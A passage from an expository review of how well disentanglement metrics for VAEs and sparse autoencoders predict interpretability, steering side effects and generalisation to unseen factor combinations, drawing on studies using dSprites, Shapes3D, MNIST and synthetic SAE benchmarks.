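4. The model can handle new combinations of familiar factor values.

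The metrics measure only the first. To test the others, researchers have had to run user studies, change the codes by hand, or hold back images during training.

### Rebuilding a picture with sliders

Ross, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Generative Models by Interactive Reconstruction*, tested the second claim. They gave people one slider per latent dimension and a simple task:

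1. The program picks two codes at random and shows the image for each. One image is the target.
2. The participant moves the sliders, and the other image changes immediately.
3. The question ends when the two images agree closely enough. Participants can skip it after 30 seconds of trying.

People should find the task easier if they know what each slider does. Ross and colleagues used dSprites and their own dataset, Sinelines, in which each curve is a straight line plus a sine wave. Both datasets have five factors. They compared a plain autoencoder, a VAE, and a model whose sliders were the true factors. For each dataset, fifteen people recruited online did the task, and each used all three models.

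| Dataset | Model | DCI disentanglement | MIG | Questions solved | Difficulty (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| dSprites | Autoencoder | 0.14 | 0.03 | 15% | 6.9 |
| dSprites | VAE | 0.40 | 0.09 | 51% | 6.2 |
| dSprites | True factors | 1.00 | 1.00 | 75% | 4.2 |
| Sinelines | Autoencoder | 0.21 | 0.03 | 34% | 5.9 |
| Sinelines | VAE | 0.40 | 0.15 | 63% | 4.1 |
| Sinelines | True factors | 1.00 | 1.00 | 83% | 4.0 |

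People answered more questions correctly with the higher-scoring models. But Ross and colleagues tested only three models per dataset, and they chose the autoencoder and the true factors because they expected the two to be far apart. The results show that scores match people's performance at the extremes, but not whether a model that scores 0.6 is easier to understand than one that scores 0.5.

The two VAEs suggest that a representation's disentanglement score might not reflect how interpretable it is. Both had a DCI disentanglement of 0.40, but participants found the Sinelines VAE almost as easy as the true factors and the dSprites VAE almost as hard as the autoencoder. Ross and colleagues also ran think-aloud sessions, which suggest a reason. One person quickly found separate Sinelines sliders for the slope and height of the line. Another was confused to find that two of the dSprites sliders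 moved the shape diagonally. That VAE had partly separated position from the other factors but had mixed the two position factors with each other.

Even with the true factors, people failed a quarter of the dSprites questions, perhaps because the task was strict. The images had to agree by 90%, measured as the white area they share divided by the total white area they cover together. A square 17 pixels wide, about the largest in dSprites, reaches only 16/18, or 89%, if it is one pixel out of place. Some of the failures were probably by people who understood the sliders but didn't move them precisely enough.

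The task can also overestimate understanding, because people who couldn't make sense of the sliders sometimes succeeded by moving them one at a time and watching the agreement figure. Ross and colleagues still think the task mostly measures understanding, partly because participants improved with practice most consistently on the clearer models.

### Traversals did worse

Ross and colleagues compared the slider task with a more conventional one in a study of another 60 people. In the conventional task, participants saw an image and judged whether its value on one latent dimension was low, medium or high, with the help of either latent traversals or sets of example images.

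This task did not reliably distinguish the true factors from the autoencoder. On Sinelines with example images, people answered 81% of questions correctly for the autoencoder and 65% for the true factors. They could often match pictures without working out what the dimension meant. People were close to guessing on rotation in dSprites because the "low" and "high" images showed almost the same angle. They also struggled with horizontal position in the traversals, where the shape moved in the same direction as the row of pictures.

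So the kind of figure most papers print was a poor way to tell a perfect representation from a muddled one, at least for people answering questions about it.

The last experiment used MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits with no labelled factors except the digit itself, so disentanglement scores were unavailable, but the slider task could still be run. With five latent dimensions, people solved 38% of questions with an autoencoder, 40% with a VAE, 62% with β-TCVAE, and 73% with a version of β-TCVAE that had learned the digit from labels. This is the best evidence that methods designed to raise disentanglement scores also help people on data without factor labels. The ordinary VAE was hardly better than the autoencoder, although it had been clearly better on dSprites.

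The MNIST results also exclude participants who solved no questions, which makes the hardest models look better than they are. Only 42% of participants stayed in the sample for the ten-dimensional autoencoder, compared with 88% for the ten-dimensional model with digit labels.

### Changing one concept and moving the others

A person who understands a slider expects it to change one thing. In *From Isolation to Entanglement*, Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested whether that expectation holds inside language models, using sentences instead of pictures.

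Mueller and colleagues studied sparse autoencoders (SAEs), which split a trained network's activity into many features, only a few of which are active at once. Researchers hope that each feature will stand for one recognisable concept, much as they hope each latent dimension will. Mueller and colleagues generated about 380,000 sentences from a grammar, so they knew each sentence's voice (active or passive), tense, sentiment and subject area. They ran the sentences through two small language models, Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B, and trained several kinds of SAE on the resulting activity.

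The SAEs had high DCI disentanglement, so most features were informative about only one concept. Completeness was low because each concept was spread over many features. A simple classifier generally kept improving until it had about ten of them. Mueller and colleagues predicted from these scores that changing a feature might fail to change its own concept but would not affect the others.

The researchers took the feature most correlated with each concept value, such as "past tense", and set it to five times its highest normal activity. They then used a classifier on the model's last layer to measure how much the evidence for every concept had changed. The evidence for the target concept usually changed as intended, but the evidence for many unrelated concepts changed too.

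They summarise this as selectivity, the effect on the target divided by the total effect on all the values of the other concepts. Average selectivity ranged from 0.25 to 0.84, depending on the SAE, the language model and the training data. Since the total covers seven to nine values, 0.25 means that a typical side effect was about half as large as the intended effect, and 0.84 means about 15%. The side effects look smaller this way than the raw figures suggest, but a high disentanglement score had not indicated that they would occur.

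When Mueller and colleagues changed two features at once, the result was almost exactly the sum of the two separate changes, with an $R^2$ of at least 0.98. Someone could therefore predict the combined result from each feature's side effects, but they would have to measure those side effects first, because they can't be inferred from the score or the feature's name.

One possible explanation, which Mueller and colleagues take from earlier work, is that most features that detect a concept in a sentence don't control what the model does with it. The size of the intervention may also matter, since five times the normal maximum takes the network far outside its usual operation. The experiment covers only four concepts in rather artificial sentences, so it shows that the problem exists but not how common it is.

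### A β-VAE whose dimensions did almost nothing

A latent dimension can also match a factor but have a negligible effect on the decoder's output. In *Posterior-Calibrated Causal Circuits in Variational Autoencoders*, Roy, Misra and colleagues (2026) trained five kinds of VAE on dSprites and four tabular datasets, such as census incomes and wine measurements, using three seeds each, for a total of 75 models. They moved each latent dimension up to three standard deviations either side of its mean and recorded the average change in the decoder's output, which they call causal effect strength.

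They also measured modularity, which here means the extent to which each dimension responds to only one group of table columns or pixels. The table compares three of the five models.

| Model | Effect, tables | Effect, dSprites | Modularity, tables | Modularity, dSprites |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard VAE | 0.135 | 0.168 | 0.087 | 0.167 |
| β-VAE | 0.043 | 0.133 | 0.132 | 0.087 |
| DIP-VAE-II | 0.167 | 0.168 | 0.081 | 0.102 |

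On the tabular data, the β-VAE had the weakest effect of the five models but the highest modularity. Roy and colleagues write that it was worst on tabular data by every metric, but their own results contradict this. On the census data, its average effect was 0.0003, so moving a dimension changed practically nothing. Like InfoM, this modularity score does not account for how little information such a code contains.

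Neither modularity nor MIG predicted how well a simple classifier performed using the codes. Specificity, which measures how far each dimension's effect is limited to particular outputs, was a better predictor. Its correlation with one measure of the classifier's performance was 0.46.

Roy and colleagues conclude that advice based on image benchmarks doesn't carry over to tables, and they suggest labeling their own image findings "dSprites-domain" until someone repeats them on other images. The caution is right, but both sides of the comparison have weaknesses. They tried only β = 4, and if the training program sums the error over all outputs, as is usual for VAEs, the same β has a much stronger effect on a table with 11 columns than on an image with 4,096 pixels.

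The dSprites results are also odd. Roy and colleagues say they used the black and white pixels unchanged, yet they report mean squared errors of 0.245 to 0.271. A uniformly grey image would have an error of 0.25, and an entirely black one about 0.04. Unless the team did rescale the pixels, these models had barely learned to reproduce the shapes.

### Squares in the right half of the picture

The fourth claim is that a model with separate dimensions for colour and shape should be able to handle new combinations of them, just as someone who has seen red triangles and blue squares can picture a blue triangle. The 14,000-model comparison couldn't test this, because its models were trained on every combination.

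Montero, Ludwig and colleagues (2021), in *The Role of Disentanglement in Generalisation*, removed images with some combinations of factor values from dSprites and Shapes3D before training, then tested whether the models could reconstruct the images left out.

| What the training images lacked | Example in dSprites | Example in Shapes3D | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| One combination of all the factors | small ellipses in one corner, turned by 120° to 240° | cylinders of one size and angle, with certain hues for floor, wall and object | success |
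| Every image with a certain pair of values | squares in the right half | oblong objects in half of the hues | failure |
| Part of one factor's range | any shape in the right half | half of the floor hues | failure |

The last row is not a fair test of disentanglement, as Montero and colleagues acknowledge, because a model can't recombine values it has never seen. The middle row is the important one because the models had seen squares on the left and other shapes on the right, and the missing images made up only a sixth of dSprites.

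The team tested ordinary VAEs, β-VAEs and FactorVAEs with several penalty strengths, so the DCI disentanglement scores covered a wide range. Models with higher scores did not reconstruct the missing combinations any better, but they made different mistakes. Low-scoring models tended to produce a blob in the right place, while high-scoring ones produced the most similar shape that had appeared there in training, such as an ellipse instead of a square.

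Since none of these models was perfectly disentangled, Montero and colleagues also trained a decoder alone, with the true factor values as input. It had a lower reconstruction error but still failed to draw the missing combinations. Giving a decoder a separate input for each factor is apparently not enough to make it generalize to new combinations. The decoder can learn a different way of drawing for each region of the code, and its training doesn't determine what it draws in regions the training data leaves out.

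One of Montero and colleagues' variants left out squares rotated by more than 90°, although near copies of them remained in the training set. A model with an encoder should have handled these squares easily, yet they report much the same results as for the other variants. *Successes and Limitations of Object-centric Models at Compositional Generalisation* (2024) avoids this problem by removing the redundant rotations and leaving out half of the heart's orientations instead.

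### The encoder gets lost too

A bad image could result from a failure in the decoder alone. If the encoder had correctly recorded "square, on the right", the representation would still deserve its score.

In *Lost in Latent Space*, Montero, Bowers and colleagues (2022) located the latent codes of factor combinations missing from the training set. To get highly disentangled models, they used a training task in which the model receives two images and the name of a factor, and must produce the first image with that factor copied from the second. The match between factors and latent dimensions typically scored above 0.95.

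The encoder misplaced the factor combinations that were missing from training. On dSprites and Shapes3D, their codes overlapped with those of combinations the model had seen. On MPI3D, the codes shifted less but were more scattered than usual. The models were therefore nearly perfectly disentangled on familiar images but not on new combinations of familiar shapes, hues and positions, a failure that can't be detected from a score computed on the training combinations.

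Some models succeeded in easier versions of the test. Montero and colleagues found that the outcome depends on how many examples are missing and on how the factors combine to make the picture. All three failures above involve shape, which affects how every other property looks.

### Two flaws and a different verdict

Mahon, Shah and Lukasiewicz (2023), in *Correcting Flaws in Common Disentanglement Metrics*, reached a more favourable conclusion about the scores, after first criticising them.

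The first flaw is that most metrics let the same latent dimension represent two factors. Suppose a dataset contains blue and yellow squares and circles. One dimension is 0 for blue squares, 1 for yellow circles, and randomly 0 or 1 for the rest, so it predicts both colour and shape with 75% accuracy. The other dimension is noise. The MIG is about 0.19. If the second dimension instead predicts shape with 70% accuracy, the code is closer to having one dimension for each factor, but the MIG drops to 0.13 because the gap between the two dimensions is smaller for shape. Mahon and colleagues assign a different dimension to each factor, as the mean correlation coefficient already does.

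The second flaw is that most metrics score dimensions one at a time, so they miss information that several dimensions hold jointly. For example, the disc drawings from the first section could be encoded in three dimensions: size, side and "match" (1 for small discs on the left and large ones on the right). Match alone carries no information about size, so the code has a perfect MIG of 1, even though side and match together determine size.

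Mahon and colleagues propose two scores to address these flaws. Single-neuron classification measures how accurately a factor's own dimension predicts it, adjusted for chance. Neuron knockout measures how much accuracy drops when a small neural network predicts the factor from all the other dimensions. In the disc code, knockout for size is 0 because the network can predict size equally well from the other two dimensions.

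Such back-up copies seem to be common in trained models. With a β-VAE on Shapes3D, a network using the whole code predicted the factors with an average accuracy of 99.8%. Removing a factor's own dimension lowered accuracy by only 8 percentage points.

They then tested new combinations as a classification problem, which leaves the decoder out of it:

1. Choose a shape and a size, and remove every image that has both.
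2. Train a model on the remaining images and encode the whole dataset.
3. Train a classifier to read shape and size from the codes, again without the removed images.
4. Test it on the removed images.

The table shows the β-VAE's accuracy, with 0% meaning no better than chance.

| Test images | dSprites shape | dSprites size | Shapes3D shape | Shapes3D size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random selection | 82% | 66% | 96% | 97% |
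| Unseen combinations | 0% | 62% | 33% | 68% |

Getting both right was much rarer, at 0% on dSprites and 15% on Shapes3D. The best model on Shapes3D, a version of PartedVAE trained with some labels, reached 30%.

The zeros may exaggerate the encoder's failure. If the training set has no small squares, a classifier can reasonably learn that small shapes are never squares and rely on that rule when the code leaves the shape in doubt. Mahon and colleagues repeated the test with a linear classifier, which can't learn such a rule exactly, and it did even worse. But that classifier averaged only 46% across all dSprites factors, compared with 89% for the neural network, so its result doesn't show whether the zeros exaggerate the encoder's failure.

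Finally, they correlated each metric with accuracy on the unseen combinations.

| Metric | All three datasets | Shapes3D only |
|---|---|---|
| Single-neuron classification | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| Neuron knockout | 0.72 | 0.71 |
| MIG | 0.57 | 0.80 |
| DCI, all parts | 0.49 | 0.72 |
| DCI disentanglement | 0.46 | 0.47 |
| DCI completeness | 0.41 | 0.82 |
| SAP | 0.31 | 0.73 |

The third dataset is MPI3D. Mahon and colleagues say these correlations contradict the 2021 finding that scores and generalization are unrelated. They object that the earlier work evaluated only the images the decoder produced, but this objection doesn't apply to the 2022 study of the codes.

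The two groups disagree less than it seems, since both found that models usually fail on new combinations. Mahon and colleagues add that better-scoring models fail somewhat less, but only Shapes3D provides much evidence for this, because accuracy on the other two datasets was too close to chance to correlate with anything. The Shapes3D evidence also depends heavily on one method, the partly labelled PartedVAE. Calculated from the published averages over all factors, the correlation between single-neuron classification and getting both shape and size right is 0.90 with all six methods, but 0.67 without PartedVAE. A high score seems to give a modest advantage on this task, but it is far from guaranteeing success.

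### Sparse autoencoders with known answers

SAEs also fail when familiar concepts appear in new combinations. Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026) found this in *Stop Probing, Start Coding*, which studied networks that store more concepts than they have dimensions, so that the concepts overlap. Older sparse coding methods search for the best few features separately for each input, while an SAE saves time by training one encoder to do this for all inputs. More training data did not eliminate the failure. They trace it mainly to the SAE's learned list of features, not to the step that decides which of them are active.

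The true features of a real language model are unknown, so a growing number of researchers test sparse autoencoders (SAEs) on artificial activations built from known features. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) used 3,200 random feature directions in a 100-dimensional space and made each sample from a sparse combination of them. The SAEs were given the correct number of features and the correct number active at once. Three types of SAE explained 67% to 73% of the variance, which would look respectable on a real model, but recovered almost none of the true features. A fourth type, TopK, recovered nearly all of them in one setting.

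Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *SynthSAEBench*, built a larger test with correlated and nested features. They too found that good reconstruction doesn't imply good features. The Matching Pursuit SAE improved its reconstructions by exploiting the overlap between features, without learning the features themselves. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) gives theoretical reasons why SAEs tend to shrink overlapping features or lose them altogether. In one example, the strongest feature no longer appears strongest.

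Some concepts don't fit in a single feature. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) tests SAEs on known circles, spheres, rings and other continuous shapes. The SAEs captured these shapes best at an intermediate level of sparsity. Outside that range, the shapes could still be recovered afterwards by combining several features. Hue and orientation pose a similar difficulty in the image datasets.

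The choice of metric also matters here. *AlignSAE* (2025) reports a MIG of 0.000 for a standard SAE on six labelled concepts, and 0.173 for one trained with the concept labels. The paper attributes the zero to the SAE spreading information over many features. This agrees with the low completeness that Mueller and colleagues measured, but MIG would also be near zero if every feature mixed all six concepts.

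### The case for known answers

These experiments are also the best defence of artificial benchmarks. An SAE that explains 70% of the variance looks like a success if the true feature directions are unknown. Montero and colleagues needed labels to remove every square from the right half of the picture and to know where the code for a square there should have been. Ross and colleagues could rank models on MNIST, but they needed dSprites and Sinelines to show how people perform when the sliders match the true factors exactly.

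A method that fails on data this simple is unlikely to work on harder data. The usual objection, that the data are unrealistic, is therefore a weaker reason to doubt a failure than a success, though it applies to both. XYSquares makes VAEs fail because of gaps between positions, which real scenes may not have. The artificial SAE tests assume that a network's activity is a sum of separate features, which may be only partly true of real networks.

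Researchers can also use known answers to check the benchmarks themselves. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) runs existing benchmarks on 35 trained SAEs and on some SAEs that the researchers deliberately broke, for example by randomising the weights or shuffling the features. It also includes an oracle that returns the true features, so a benchmark that doesn't rank the oracle above the broken SAEs is not measuring what it should.

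For SAEs trained on images, such checks remain limited. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) describes one benchmark made from collages of separate objects and another with realistic birds whose features researchers can swap. The second was designed for a different kind of model, so image SAEs still lack a test on complex pictures where the right answer is known.
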